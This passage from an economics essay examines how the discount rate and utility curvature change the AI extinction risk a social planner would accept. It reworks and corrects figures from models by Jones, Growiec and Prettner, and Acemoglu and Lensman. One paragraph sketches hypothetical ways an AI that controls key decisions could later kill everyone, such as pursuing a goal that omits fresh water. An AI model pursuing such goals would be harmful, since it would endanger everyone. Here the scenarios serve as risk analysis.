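| 0.1% | 75% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| 0.5% | 62% | 6.2% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 50% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 36% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
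| 5% | 20% | 9.5% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 11% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 3.0% |

The discount rate at which the acceptable risk is highest rises with γ. It is 0.7 percent for γ = 1.1, 2.6 percent for γ = 1.5, 4.8 percent for γ = 2 and 9.3 percent for γ = 3. As the discount rate falls, the acceptable risk rises until the rate reaches this level, then declines. For γ = 1, the acceptable risk is highest at a discount rate of zero, so lowering the rate always raises it.

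Faster growth with AI also moves the peak in acceptable risk to a higher discount rate. In the limiting case of a singularity, the peak disappears, and lowering the discount rate always lowers the acceptable risk. So when Jones uses γ = 1.01 as a stand-in for log utility, lowering D from 2 to 0.55 percent slightly reduces the acceptable risk of a singularity, from 93 to 91 percent. For 10 percent growth, the formula instead gives an increase from 35 to 56 percent at the same γ. Jones describes the results for 10 percent growth as very similar to those for a singularity, which is true for γ = 2 and γ = 3 but not for γ = 1.01.

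The direction of the discount rate's effect is easy to get wrong. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) summarizes Jones's result as societies with lower discount rates taking on more AI risk. The post assumes γ above 1, and in that case Jones finds this effect only when AI also lengthens people's lives.

The log results for a patient planner depend on the extreme assumption that consumption can grow without limit. At D = 0.1 percent, half of the extra welfare arrives more than 1,700 years from now, when growth of 10 percent a year would have multiplied consumption by about 10⁷³. If consumption can never exceed a million times today's level, the economy reaches that limit in 138 years with AI and in 691 years without it. The limit lowers the acceptable risk only from 36 to 34 percent at D = 2 percent, but from 75 to 15 percent at D = 0.1 percent. With the limit in place,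 the log planner's acceptable risk also peaks, at about 40 percent near D = 1 percent, and then falls to zero as D approaches zero.

### Patience widens the disagreement over curvature

A planner with log utility accepts about twice as much risk as one with γ = 2 at D = 10 percent, 7 times as much at 2 percent, and 140 times as much at 0.1 percent. The gap is small for an impatient planner, who cares mostly about the next couple of decades, before AI has made people rich enough for the two utility functions to differ much. It grows with patience because a patient planner cares mostly about very rich people far in the future. With γ = 2, those people are hardly better off than people who are merely rich, while under log utility their welfare rises without limit as they get richer. Agreeing on a near-zero rate therefore does not bring people closer to agreement on AI unless they also agree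 on γ.

At an extinction risk of 10 percent, a planner with log utility adopts AI at every rate in the table, while a planner with γ = 2 or 3 refuses at every rate. With γ = 1.5, the planner adopts AI only if D is between about 1.7 and 4 percent. Below that range, the planner refuses because there is too much future to lose, and above it, because the benefits take too long to arrive.

Choosing ρ and γ together to match market interest rates narrows the range only a little. With an interest rate of 5 percent, growth of 2 percent and a constant population, the Ramsey rule pairs γ = 1 with ρ = 3 percent, γ = 1.5 with ρ = 2 percent, and γ = 2 with ρ = 1 percent. The acceptable risks for these pairs are 29, 10 and 3.5 percent, respectively.

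### Growiec and Prettner's results

Growiec and Prettner calculate the same threshold with different inputs. They assume consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without AI and by 5 to 40 percent with it, since they expect a fully automated economy to grow about as fast as its stock of computing power. Population does not appear separately, so their ρ corresponds to D. For 30 percent growth, their calibration gives these acceptable one-time risks.

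| ρ | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 0.0013% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 0.0002% |

Patience has the same effects as in Jones's model. With log utility (γ = 1), the acceptable risk rises steadily as ρ falls. Slower AI growth lowers the acceptable risk, but at 5 percent growth it still rises from 6 to 45 percent as ρ falls. With γ = 1.5, it is nearly flat for ρ between 5 and 3 percent, peaking at a ρ of about 3.6 percent, and then drops by more than two thirds as ρ falls further. With γ = 2, it falls throughout. Growiec and Prettner's remark that more patient planners accept more risk is true within their range of rates when γ is 1 or close to it, but wrong for γ = 1.5, the value they call realistic.

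One passage of the paper also gives the threshold for γ = 1.5 and ρ = 3 percent as 0.0028 percent. The correct figure is 0.28 percent (0.0028 as a fraction), which appears in the paper's later discussion.

At γ = 0.7, most of the results can't show how patience affects the acceptable risk, because total welfare is often infinite. For welfare to be finite without AI, ρ has to exceed 0.525 percent. With AI, it has to exceed 1.5 percent for 5 percent growth, 3 percent for 10 percent growth and 12 percent for 40 percent growth. At ρ = 0.2 percent, welfare is infinite both with and without AI, so the planner cannot compare them. In the other unusable cases, it is infinite only with AI. Of the 20 combinations of ρ and AI growth, only three have finite welfare both with and without AI. For 5 percent growth, the acceptable risk is 22 percent at ρ = 5 percent and 40 percent at ρ = 3 percent. For 10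 percent growth, it is 56 percent at ρ = 5 percent.

A planner can accept a high risk of extinction and still care a great deal about safety. Growiec and Prettner also ask what share of consumption the planner would give up, every year and forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction from an AI that brings 30 percent growth. With log utility, the answer is 81 percent at ρ = 5 percent, 87 percent at 3 percent, 98 percent at 1 percent, and all but about a ten-millionth at 0.2 percent. So the planner who would accept an 88 percent risk to get AI would also give up almost all its consumption to make that AI safe. The acceptable risk compares risky AI with no AI, while the consumption share compares risky AI with safe AI, and both are high when the planner expects AI to be enormously valuable.

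### Why their tolerances are so small

With γ = 1.5 and ρ = 3 percent, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model accepts an extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. With γ = 2, the limit is about 1 in 87,000. Both limits assume that starting consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. The paper describes starting consumption only as today's level, but the multiple can be calculated from its log-utility results, where v is the logarithm of starting consumption relative to subsistence. An acceptable risk of 33.7 percent at ρ = 5 percent requires a v of 10.76, and e^10.76 is about 47,000.

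For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that puts subsistence at 85 cents a year. With log utility, v is about 11, which implies that preventing one expected death is worth $17 million, not far above official US values. But v rises much faster with starting consumption when γ is higher, so the implied value of a life reaches about $690 million at γ = 1.5 and $75 billion at γ = 2.

The next table keeps their growth rates but uses Jones's v of 6 throughout.

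| ρ | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 16% | 8.7% |
| 3% | 59% | 16% | 7.8% |
| 1% | 78% | 12% | 4.8% |
| 0.2% | 91% | 4.3% | 1.4% |

At ρ = 3 percent, the acceptable risk is 57 times as high as before with γ = 1.5 and about 6,800 times as high with γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner note that AI experts and technology leaders have repeatedly put the risk of extinction above 10 percent. With γ = 1.5 and ρ = 3 percent, a planner who put the risk at exactly 10 percent would refuse AI under Growiec and Prettner's calibration and adopt it under Jones's.

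Patience has almost the same effect in both tables. When ρ falls from 3 to 0.2 percent with γ = 1.5, the acceptable risk shrinks by a factor of about 3.5 in each. For γ well above 1, a higher v divides the acceptable risk by roughly the same factor at every rate. The conclusion that patience makes such a planner more cautious therefore holds despite the problem with starting consumption, but the claim that AI must be almost perfectly safe does not.

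Setting utility to zero at subsistence is reasonable if subsistence has a realistic value. Jones observes that US living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed countries, which are not far above those of most people in history. Putting subsistence at one fiftieth of today's US consumption, or $800 a year, gives a v of about 12 for γ = 1.5 and 49 for γ = 2. At ρ = 3 percent and 30 percent growth, the acceptable risks are 8.8 and 1.1 percent. This planner is more cautious than Jones's, but with γ = 1.5 would still accept about 30 times as much risk as Growiec and Prettner's planner, and with γ = 2 about 900 times as much.

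Jones's method sets v at 6 for an average American, which also fixes the consumption level at which life is no better than death. That level is about $100 a year with log utility, $2,500 with γ = 1.5, $5,700 with γ = 2, and $11,100 with γ = 3. Billions of people live on less than $5,700 a year, and most of them would surely disagree that their lives are worthless. So with a high γ, this kind of utility function cannot fit both what Americans pay for safety and the fact that poor people value their lives. Fitting what Americans pay matters more for the decision about AI, because AI growth raises consumption from today's level. But a planner who counts the whole world's population would need a better account of people who start far below the American average.

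## When the benefits or the extinction come late

An AI that raised growth to 10 percent a year would probably also produce new medicines. Jones therefore adds a second benefit to the model: AI cuts the mortality rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This benefit builds up slowly. With AI, 78 percent of the people alive at the start are still alive after 50 years, compared with 61 percent without it. After 100 years, the shares are 61 and 37 percent. Extinction can also come late, if AI turns deadly only after people have relied on it for decades. Either delay makes the planner's answer depend more on ρ.

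### Longer lives as a lower discount rate

Mortality is part of the effective discount rate. If AI lowers mortality from m₀ to m_AI, the world with AI gets a lower rate than the world without it:

D₀ = ρ − b + m₀

D_AI = ρ − b + m_AI

With bounded utility, a year of life is worth nearly the same in both worlds once people are rich. The value of the future is then roughly the utility ceiling divided by D, so the acceptable risk is close to

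δ* ≈ 1 − D_AI/D₀

For a singularity, Jones's exact formula rearranges to

1 − δ* = (D_AI/D₀) · (1 − δ*_c)

where δ*_c is the acceptable risk of a singularity that brings wealth but not longer lives. With γ = 2 and v = 6, Jones's two cases work out as follows.

| | ρ − b = 1% | ρ − b = −0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| D₀ | 2% | 0.55% |
| D_AI | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| D_AI/D₀ | 0.75 | 0.091 |
| Acceptable risk, wealth only | 7.1% | 3.1% |
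| Acceptable risk, wealth and longer lives | 30% | 91% |

The planner accepts a 30 percent risk in the baseline (1 − 0.75 × 0.929) and a 91 percent risk with less discounting (1 − 0.091 × 0.969). Lowering the discount rate makes the planner more cautious if AI brings only wealth, but far less cautious if it also lengthens lives.

The curvature of utility hardly matters here. With γ = 3, the figures in the last row would be 27 and 91 percent. Replacing the singularity with 10 percent growth also changes little. Jones describes longer lives as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both concern how long people live. A ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't limit the value of longer lives.

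*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden 2024), a summary for non-economists, shows the same effect in Jones's first model, where the planner runs the AI for a while and then switches it off. If the population grows at a rate n while the AI is running, the stopping rule becomes v(c) = g/(h − n). Population growth of 1 percent a year therefore offsets half of a 2 percent hazard. With this growth, a planner with γ = 2 who would otherwise never switch on the AI runs it for 4.5 years.

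### Does the population have to grow forever?

The 91 percent figure depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays constant, which means that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. A population that would have been constant without AI grows by 0.5 percent a year with it, and is 148 times as large after 1,000 years. At D_AI = 0.05 percent, half of the welfare in the world with AI arrives more than 1,386 years from now, when the population is over a thousand times as large as today.

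Patience works in the opposite direction here because, as with log utility, AI opens a gap between the two worlds that never stops widening. The assumption also implies that people who live longer have more children. At a birth rate of 1 percent a year, a person who lives 100 years accounts for one birth on average, and one who lives 200 years accounts for two.

The exact figure of 91 percent means little, because it comes from a discount rate chosen just above the point where welfare becomes infinite. At ρ − b = −0.49 percent, the planner would accept a 98 percent risk, and at −0.5 percent, any risk short of certain extinction. If the population stopped growing once it had doubled, the planner with ρ − b = −0.45 percent would accept a risk of 42 percent instead of 91 percent. If it stopped growing at ten times today's size, the same planner would accept 68 percent.

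Jones anticipates the objection and gives an example in which a high extinction risk is acceptable without permanent population growth. Suppose the same number of people are born every year, each lives for a fixed number of years, and there is no discounting. Doubling the length of life doubles the number of people alive at any time, and then the population stops growing. Total welfare per year also doubles, so the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 50 percent in exchange for the longer lives.

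But 50 percent is the most that this example can justify, and it requires ρ = 0. To see what happens at other rates, suppose that the number of births is fixed and people die at a constant rate, as in Jones's main model. Each person's life is then worth u/(ρ + m), whether they are alive now or born later. Ignoring gains in consumption, the acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − (ρ + m_AI)/(ρ + m₀)

If mortality halves from 1 to 0.5 percent, the acceptable extinction risk is 8 percent at ρ = 5 percent, 12.5 percent at 3 percent, 25 percent at 1 percent and 45 percent at 0.1 percent. With γ = 2, adding the singularity raises these figures to 18, 20, 29 and 46 percent, so the extra wealth matters much more to an impatient planner than to a patient one. At ρ = 0.55 percent, Jones's low-discounting case with a birth rate of 1 percent, the acceptable risk including the singularity is 34 percent. In Jones's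 reply, patience therefore still raises the acceptable risk when AI lengthens lives, but only to about a third of the 91 percent.

### Whose patience counts

The same formula describes a selfish person who cares only about their own remaining years. To them, extinction and ordinary death are equally bad. If they discount their future at 1 percent a year, they would accept a 25 percent risk of dying now to halve their later mortality.

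Houlden describes a later version of Jones's model that uses two discount rates. People discount the later years of their own lives at an individual rate, and the planner discounts later generations at a social rate. With an individual rate of 1 percent and bounded utility, doubling life expectancy makes every life a third more valuable, whenever the person is born. If the number of births stays the same, the social rate then cancels out, as in Ord's proof, and the acceptable extinction risk, counting only the benefit of longer lives, is 25 percent.

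Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, accordingly gives 25 percent as the risk worth taking to halve mortality and adds that this is "true even if the social discount rate falls to zero". The 2023 paper's figure was 91 percent, from a model that used one rate to discount both people's own futures and the welfare of later generations. Once the two are separated, the ethical argument for treating generations equally no longer raises the acceptable risk. That risk depends instead on how people value their own old age, and market behaviour is better evidence about that than about what later generations deserve.

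### Total or average welfare

All of these results count total welfare, so a future with more people is better. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner consider a planner who cares only about the average welfare of the people alive at each date. The discount rate then no longer includes individual mortality, but it still includes extinction risk. If AI halves mortality, more people are alive each year, but their average welfare is unchanged, so this planner places no value on longer lives. The acceptable risks fall back to 7.1 and 3.1 percent.

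Growiec and Prettner also allow for intermediate views, in which population counts but less than proportionally. For example, the planner could multiply average welfare by the square root of the population. The next table compares these views for a singularity with γ = 2, assuming that the population would be constant without AI and that AI halves mortality.

| How the planner counts people | ρ = 2% | ρ = 0.55% |
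|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Square root of population, fixed birth rate | 19% | 47% |
| Total welfare, fixed number of births | 23% | 34% |
| Total welfare, fixed birth rate | 30% | 91% |

Patience makes the planner more cautious in the first row and less cautious in the others. Two people could agree on ρ, γ and the medical benefits of AI and still disagree about whether patience should make the planner more or less cautious.

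Both extremes are hard to accept. On the average view, an extra century of life adds no value, and on the total view, doubling the population fully makes up for a lost chance of survival. Houlden notes the familiar consequence that a planner who maximises expected total welfare will keep taking 50–50 gambles between extinction and slightly more than doubling welfare. After ten such gambles, humanity has about one chance in a thousand of still existing.

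The choice between the two views also matters more here than in the models without longer lives. Growiec and Prettner point out that switching between them is equivalent to changing ρ only if adopting AI doesn't change population growth.

Jones also cautions that the model treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction, though many people think extinction is worse. The two are equivalent only if the birth rate is fixed, so that a smaller population has fewer children in every later generation. If the number of births is fixed instead, the population recovers from the deaths but not from extinction. In that case, with a mortality rate of 1 percent, a 10 percent chance of extinction is 1.5 times as bad as losing 10 percent of the population at ρ = 2 percent, and 11 times as bad at ρ = 0.1 percent. A patient planner therefore has good reason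 to treat the two differently, even if they don't value the survival of the species for its own sake.

### Extinction on a known date

Growiec and Prettner consider several ways in which AI could kill everyone long after taking over the important decisions. An AI whose goal leaves out something people need, such as fresh water, might do no harm until it finds a way to run the economy without that resource. Pollution or other side effects might build up. Or the AI might stop working after people have forgotten how to run the economy themselves.

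In the simplest version, AI brings fast growth but everyone dies in year T. If utility is already near its ceiling ū, the years after T would have been worth e^(−ρT) · ū/ρ, out of a total of about ū/ρ. Certain extinction in year T is therefore about as bad as an immediate extinction risk of

δ = e^(−ρT)

The planner adopts AI if this is below the acceptable one-time risk δ*, so the earliest tolerable date is

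T* = ln(1/δ*)/ρ

With γ = 1.5, ρ = 3 percent and AI growth of 30 percent a year, Growiec and Prettner calculate an acceptable one-time risk of 0.28 percent. The formula gives 5.88/0.03, or 196 years, which matches their direct calculation. The table shows their results for 30 percent growth, in years after the AI takeover. The last column repeats the calculation for γ = 1.5 with Jones's value of a life-year, v = 6.

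| ρ | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 1.5, v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 118 | 225 | 38 |
| 3% | 42 | 196 | 379 | 63 |
| 1% | 85 | 613 | 1,186 | 214 |
| 0.2% | 267 | 3,567 | 6,551 | 1,571 |

The date is later for a more patient planner in every column. For γ = 1.5, this is mostly because a patient planner discounts future extinction more slowly. If the acceptable one-time risk stayed at 0.28 percent, lowering ρ from 3 to 0.2 percent would move the date from 196 to about 2,940 years. The fall in the acceptable risk to 0.08 percent adds the remaining 630 years.

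The high starting consumption in Growiec and Prettner's calibration changes the tolerable date, T*, less than it changes the acceptable one-time risk, δ*, because T* depends on the logarithm of δ*. At ρ = 3 percent and γ = 1.5, δ* is 57 times smaller than with Jones's v, but T* is only three times later. The speed of AI growth also has little effect on T*, as long as utility is bounded. At the same ρ and γ, T* is 228 years with 5 percent growth and 194 years with 40 percent.

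With log utility, the simple equivalence understates the loss, because people living after T would have been much richer than people before it. At ρ = 3 percent, a year of life 42 years from now counts 28 percent as much as a year now, but the years from then on contain 45 percent of all the discounted welfare in the world with AI. The log planner's acceptable one-time risk is also 45 percent.

With log utility, a more patient planner accepts a higher risk of immediate extinction but is less willing to accept certain extinction later. At ρ = 0.2 percent, the planner accepts an 88 percent risk of immediate extinction but refuses an AI that is sure to kill everyone in 200 years. The immediate gamble leaves a 12 percent chance of an endless and extremely rich future, which holds nearly all the value for this planner. A fixed extinction date rules out that future. At ρ = 5 percent, the planner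 refuses a 35 percent immediate risk but would accept certain extinction in 31 years.

A planner using a market-based rate can therefore approve an AI that is sure to kill most of today's children. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to reject such a rate for this decision, even if interest rates support it. The results at near-zero rates have a different weakness, because they assume that humanity would survive forever without AI, and that assumption matters a great deal over thousands of years.

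### A chance of extinction in 50 years

If late extinction is possible but not certain, and utility is bounded, a probability p of extinction in year T is equivalent to an immediate risk of about p · e^(−ρT). Growiec and Prettner calculate the highest acceptable p for extinction after 50 years, on top of a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction. The next table gives their results for 30 percent growth. The last column again uses v = 6 and leaves out the immediate risk.

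| ρ | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 1.5, v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 3.3% | 100% |
| 3% | 100% | 1.2% | 68% |
| 1% | 84% | 0.35% | 19% |
| 0.2% | 89% | 0.08% | 4.8% |

An entry of 100 percent means the planner would adopt AI even if extinction in year 50 were certain. With γ = 2, Growiec and Prettner's planner refuses AI in every case, because the 0.003 percent immediate risk alone is too high.

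For γ = 1.5, ρ matters far more when extinction would come in 50 years than when it would come immediately. In Growiec and Prettner's calculations, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction differs by a factor of 3.5 between ρ = 0.2 percent and ρ = 5 percent, while the acceptable risk of extinction 50 years from now differs by a factor of 39. With v = 6, a planner at ρ = 3 percent would adopt an AI with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone 50 years from now, while a planner at ρ = 0.2 percent would refuse one with a 5 percent chance.

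With log utility, the acceptable probability of extinction first falls and then rises as ρ is lowered, which is easier to see with slower AI growth. At 5 percent growth, the acceptable probability is 56 percent at ρ = 5 percent, 33 percent at 3 percent, 29 percent at 1 percent and 47 percent at 0.2 percent. Lowering ρ from 5 percent first makes the planner more cautious, because extinction in 50 years counts for more. Below about 1 percent, 50 years of discounting makes little difference, so late extinction is almost as bad as immediate extinction. Lowering ρ further then makes the log planner accept more risk, as it does when extinction is immediate.

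### Danger that grows with wealth

Growiec and Prettner's last model has no extinction date. Instead, AI-driven growth creates a continuing hazard that rises with consumption. They try two versions:

h(t) = ε · log c(t)

h(t) = h̄ · (1 − e^(−ζ(c(t)−1)))

In the first case, steady growth adds the same amount to the hazard every year, without limit, and ε sets how dangerous a given level of consumption is. In the second case, the hazard approaches a maximum, h̄, as people get richer, and ζ sets how quickly. The aim is to find the highest ε or h̄ at which the planner still adopts AI.

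They describe a higher ρ as a "double-edged sword" because it reduces the weight of both future danger and future growth. In their results, the effect on the danger is larger. In the second version, the acceptable hazard h̄ rises with ρ for every curvature and every growth rate they try, from 5 to 40 percent. With γ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2 percent, no hazard is acceptable, because welfare without AI is already infinite.

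The first version shows the same pattern wherever the calculation gives a usable number. The three apparent exceptions, all with γ close to 1, are 5 percent growth at ρ = 3 percent and both 5 and 10 percent growth at ρ = 5 percent. The reported ε is about zero in these cases, almost certainly because the numerical method failed. AI without any danger would make the planner better off in all three, so some small danger must be acceptable. For 5 percent growth, a rough calculation gives an ε of about 0.00018 at ρ = 3 percent and 0.00021 at ρ = 5 percent, which continues the rise from 0.00003 at ρ = 0.2 percent and 0.00012 at ρ = 1 percent.

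For γ = 1.5 and 2, Growiec and Prettner report values of about zero throughout and conclude that the planner should never adopt an AI of this kind. That conclusion is too strong for the same reason. With γ = 1.5, ρ = 3 percent and 30 percent growth, the acceptable ε is about 0.000004, which means a starting hazard of roughly 0.004 percent a year. This hazard is very small but not zero, and it also falls as ρ falls.

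The contrast with immediate extinction is clearest for log utility. The table below uses 30 percent growth, and its third column converts ε into the probability of extinction within 50 years.

| ρ | Acceptable immediate risk | Acceptable risk over 50 years, unlimited hazard | Acceptable maximum yearly hazard h̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 65% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 45% | 55% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 69% | 29% | 1.1% |
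| 0.2% | 88% | 6% | 0.4% |

With the same utility function and AI growth, a more patient planner is bolder when the danger is immediate and more cautious when it continues. If the danger never goes away, surviving the first few decades doesn't secure the future.

The second version is simple enough to check by hand. With 30 percent growth, the hazard gets close to its maximum within a few years, so it is nearly constant. A constant hazard h adds to the discount rate and lowers the value of a future at the utility ceiling from ū/ρ to ū/(ρ + h). This is equivalent to an immediate extinction risk of h/(ρ + h), so for small risks the acceptable hazard is about

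h* ≈ ρ · δ*

For γ = 1.5 and ρ = 3 percent, the acceptable hazard is 0.0084 percent a year, close to the 0.0088 percent that Growiec and Prettner report. It falls by a factor of about 55 when ρ falls to 0.2 percent, because δ* shrinks by a factor of 3.5 and ρ by a factor of 15.

With log utility and a very low ρ, the acceptable hazard is about ρ · (√(g_AI/g₀) − 1), or roughly three times ρ at these growth rates. It therefore approaches zero as ρ does, even though the acceptable immediate risk rises to 94 percent.

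A random extinction date is also much worse than a known one for a planner with bounded utility. At γ = 1.5 and ρ = 3 percent, the planner accepts certain extinction after 196 years. But the highest hazard the planner accepts is 0.0088 percent a year, which means an average survival time of about 11,400 years. Most of the expected loss from a random date comes from the chance of extinction in the first few decades, when discounting has hardly reduced the loss.

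Using Jones's v again makes the planner less strict, but a more patient planner still accepts less risk. With v = 6, γ = 1.5 and 30 percent growth, the highest acceptable constant hazard is 0.9 percent a year at ρ = 5 percent, 0.54 percent at 3 percent, 0.13 percent at 1 percent and 0.009 percent at 0.2 percent. An AI with a permanent hazard of 0.1 percent a year, or about a 10 percent chance of extinction per century, would be acceptable at the first three rates, but its hazard would be more than ten times the limit at ρ = 0.2 percent.

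## How fast to adopt while the harms are still unknown

In the models so far, the planner knows how likely AI is to cause extinction and decides once whether to adopt it. A government that doesn't know how dangerous AI is can instead allow it in the safest uses first, watch for trouble, and widen its use if none appears. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out how quickly the government should expand adoption.

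### One sector at a time

The model economy has many sectors, and each uses either an old technology or a new one. The old technology's quality, Q_O, grows at rate g_O, and the new technology's quality, Q_N, grows at a faster rate, g_N. A sector produces Q_O a year if it uses the old technology and αQ_N if it uses the new one, where α measures how well the new technology suits that sector.

A disaster occurs if the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. Every sector using it then suffers damage of dQ_N a year, where d differs between sectors (Acemoglu and Lensman call it δ). Each sector then tries to switch back to the old technology, but with probability η it can't. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that they harm learning.

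The planner does not know whether a disaster is coming and gives it a probability μ. If it is coming, it arrives at a rate λ a year, so each year without one is evidence that none is coming. If μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent, μ falls to 13 percent after 10 years without a disaster, 8 percent after 20 and 3 percent after 40.

At every moment, the planner compares the gain from using the new technology in a sector with the expected loss. The gain is αQ_N − Q_O a year. The yearly chance that a disaster strikes and the sector gets stuck is μλη. A stuck sector yields (α − d)Q_N a year, which is negative if the damage exceeds the output, while a sector that switches back yields Q_O. With both streams discounted at ρ, the planner uses the new technology if

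αQ_N − Q_O > μλη · [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Dividing by Q_N and solving for d gives the damage threshold, L. A sector should adopt if its potential damage d is below L, where

L − α = (ρ − g_N) · [(α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − g_O)]

Here q is the logarithm of Q_N/Q_O, so e^(−q) is the old technology's quality as a share of the new one's. As time passes without a disaster, μ falls and q rises. Both changes raise L, so more sectors adopt. The main version of the model assumes that d is at least α in every sector, so the damage after a disaster is always at least as large as the sector's output.

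### Why patience slows adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman state no result for ρ, but one follows from the formula. Differentiating L gives

dL/dρ = (L − α)/(ρ − g_N) + (ρ − g_N) · e^(−q)/(ρ − g_O)²

The second term is always positive, and the first is positive whenever any sector adopts, because adoption requires L to exceed α. So L rises with ρ. Since μ and q don't depend on ρ, a more patient planner has adopted the technology in fewer sectors at every date until adoption is complete.

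Suppose α is 1, the new technology is twice as good as the old one (e^(−q) = 0.5), and a sector that uses the new one has a 1 percent chance a year of getting stuck in a disaster (μλη = 0.01). The old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 3 percent. The last column assumes that d is spread evenly between 1 and 5.

| ρ | Damage threshold L | Share of sectors that adopt |
|---|---|---|
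| 3.1% | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 3.5% | 1.08 | 2% |
| 4% | 1.25 | 6% |
| 5% | 1.67 | 17% |
| 6% | 2.13 | 28% |

In a sector with d = 1.5, using the new technology for a year gains half of the technology's yearly output, whatever ρ is. At ρ = 6 percent, getting stuck would lose the sector 29 years of that output. The expected loss is 0.29 years of output, which is less than the gain, so the planner adopts. At ρ = 3.1 percent, getting stuck would lose the sector 545 years of output, and the expected loss is 5.5 years, eleven times the gain.

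As ρ falls toward g_N, adoption stops altogether. The damage grows at g_N, so a planner who discounts at just above g_N gives damage in the distant future almost as much weight as damage today. The total discounted damage becomes enormous, while waiting another year still gives up only one year's gain.

With γ = 0.7, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepted almost any risk for the prospect of nearly infinite welfare, because the choice was now or never. Here the planner can wait for better evidence and still get nearly all of that welfare.

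The model cannot be run at a near-zero rate, because ρ has to be above g_N for total welfare to be finite. Even without the new technology, ρ would have to exceed 2 percent. An AI that raised growth to 10 percent a year, as in Jones's model, would require a ρ above 10 percent. The very cautious planner in the first row of the table, with ρ = 3.1 percent, would count as impatient in most of the other models.

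### The published example at other rates

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20 percent initial chance of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years if one is coming (λ = 5 percent), and a 50 percent chance that a sector gets stuck. The two technologies start out equally good, α is 1, and d runs from 1 to 5. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and ρ is 4 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

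The formula gives the following dates at other values of ρ, in years from the start and assuming that no disaster happens.

| ρ | First sectors adopt (g_N = 2.6%) | All sectors have adopted (g_N = 2.6%) | Chance of disaster by then | All sectors have adopted (g_N = 3.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 29 | 83 | 0.4% | no answer |
| 3% | 25 | 61 | 1.2% | no answer |
| 4% | 18 | 43 | 2.8% | 59 |
| 4.5% | 16 | 39 | 3.4% | 39 |
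| 5% | 14 | 36 | 4.0% | 32 |
| 6% | 12 | 31 | 5.0% | 24 |

Lowering ρ from 6 to 3 percent doubles the time to full adoption at the slower growth rate. The planner with ρ = 3 percent waits until the chance of disaster falls to about 1 percent, while the one with ρ = 6 percent waits only until it falls to 5 percent.

The last column shows that the paper's best-known result, that a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, depends on ρ. Faster growth makes a disaster worse, but it also makes the new technology more useful in the meantime. At the published ρ of 4 percent, the first effect is larger, and faster growth delays full adoption by 16 years. At 4.5 percent the two effects cancel, and at 5 percent or more the faster-growing technology reaches full adoption first. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that faster growth reduces adoption after some date, but at the higher rates every sector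 has adopted before that date.

### Linear utility and growing damage

The planner in this model has linear utility (γ = 0), so an extra dollar is worth the same however rich people are. Under the Ramsey rule, ρ then equals the interest rate, which is why Acemoglu and Lensman set ρ at 4 percent. With γ = 1 and 2 percent growth, a 4 percent interest rate would imply a ρ of 2 percent.

Curvature in the utility function would also change the rate of time preference at which the planner becomes extremely cautious. With log utility, permanently losing a tenth of everyone's income reduces welfare by the same amount each year, no matter how rich people become. The total welfare loss is then proportional to 1/ρ instead of 1/(ρ − g_N), so it becomes enormous only as ρ approaches zero.

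Linear utility also understates how bad the worst outcomes are. If a disaster came just after full adoption in the published example, half of the sectors would be stuck with the technology, and damage averaging three times their output would exceed the output of the whole economy. A planner with linear utility counts this loss dollar for dollar, while one with γ of 1 or more would make large sacrifices to avoid it. Risk aversion would probably slow adoption further, but Acemoglu and Lensman leave it to future work.

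The assumption that damage grows with the technology matters even more. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman also try damage that stays constant. If the technology keeps improving, its benefits eventually exceed a constant harm, so even a sector stuck with it ends up better off. Getting stuck then means a limited number of bad years, and the planner adopts much sooner. With constant damage, faster growth always speeds adoption.

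Patience still slows adoption here, because a patient planner gives more weight to the later bad years, but the effect is much smaller. The next table uses the numbers from the first example (e^(−q) = 0.5 and μλη = 0.01) and gives both thresholds as multiples of the new technology's current yearly output.

| ρ | Threshold if damage grows with the technology | Threshold if damage stays constant |
|---|---|---|
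| 0.1% | no answer | 2.4 |
| 3% | no answer | 3.1 |
| 4% | 1.25 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 1.67 | 3.7 |
| 6% | 2.13 | 4.1 |

With constant damage, the adoption rule works even at ρ = 0.1 percent. Total welfare is infinite at that rate, but the two options differ for only a few decades, so the difference in welfare between them is finite. Reducing ρ from 6 to 0.1 percent lowers the threshold by about 40 percent and never stops adoption. The extreme caution near ρ = g_N therefore comes from damage that grows forever and is never repaired.

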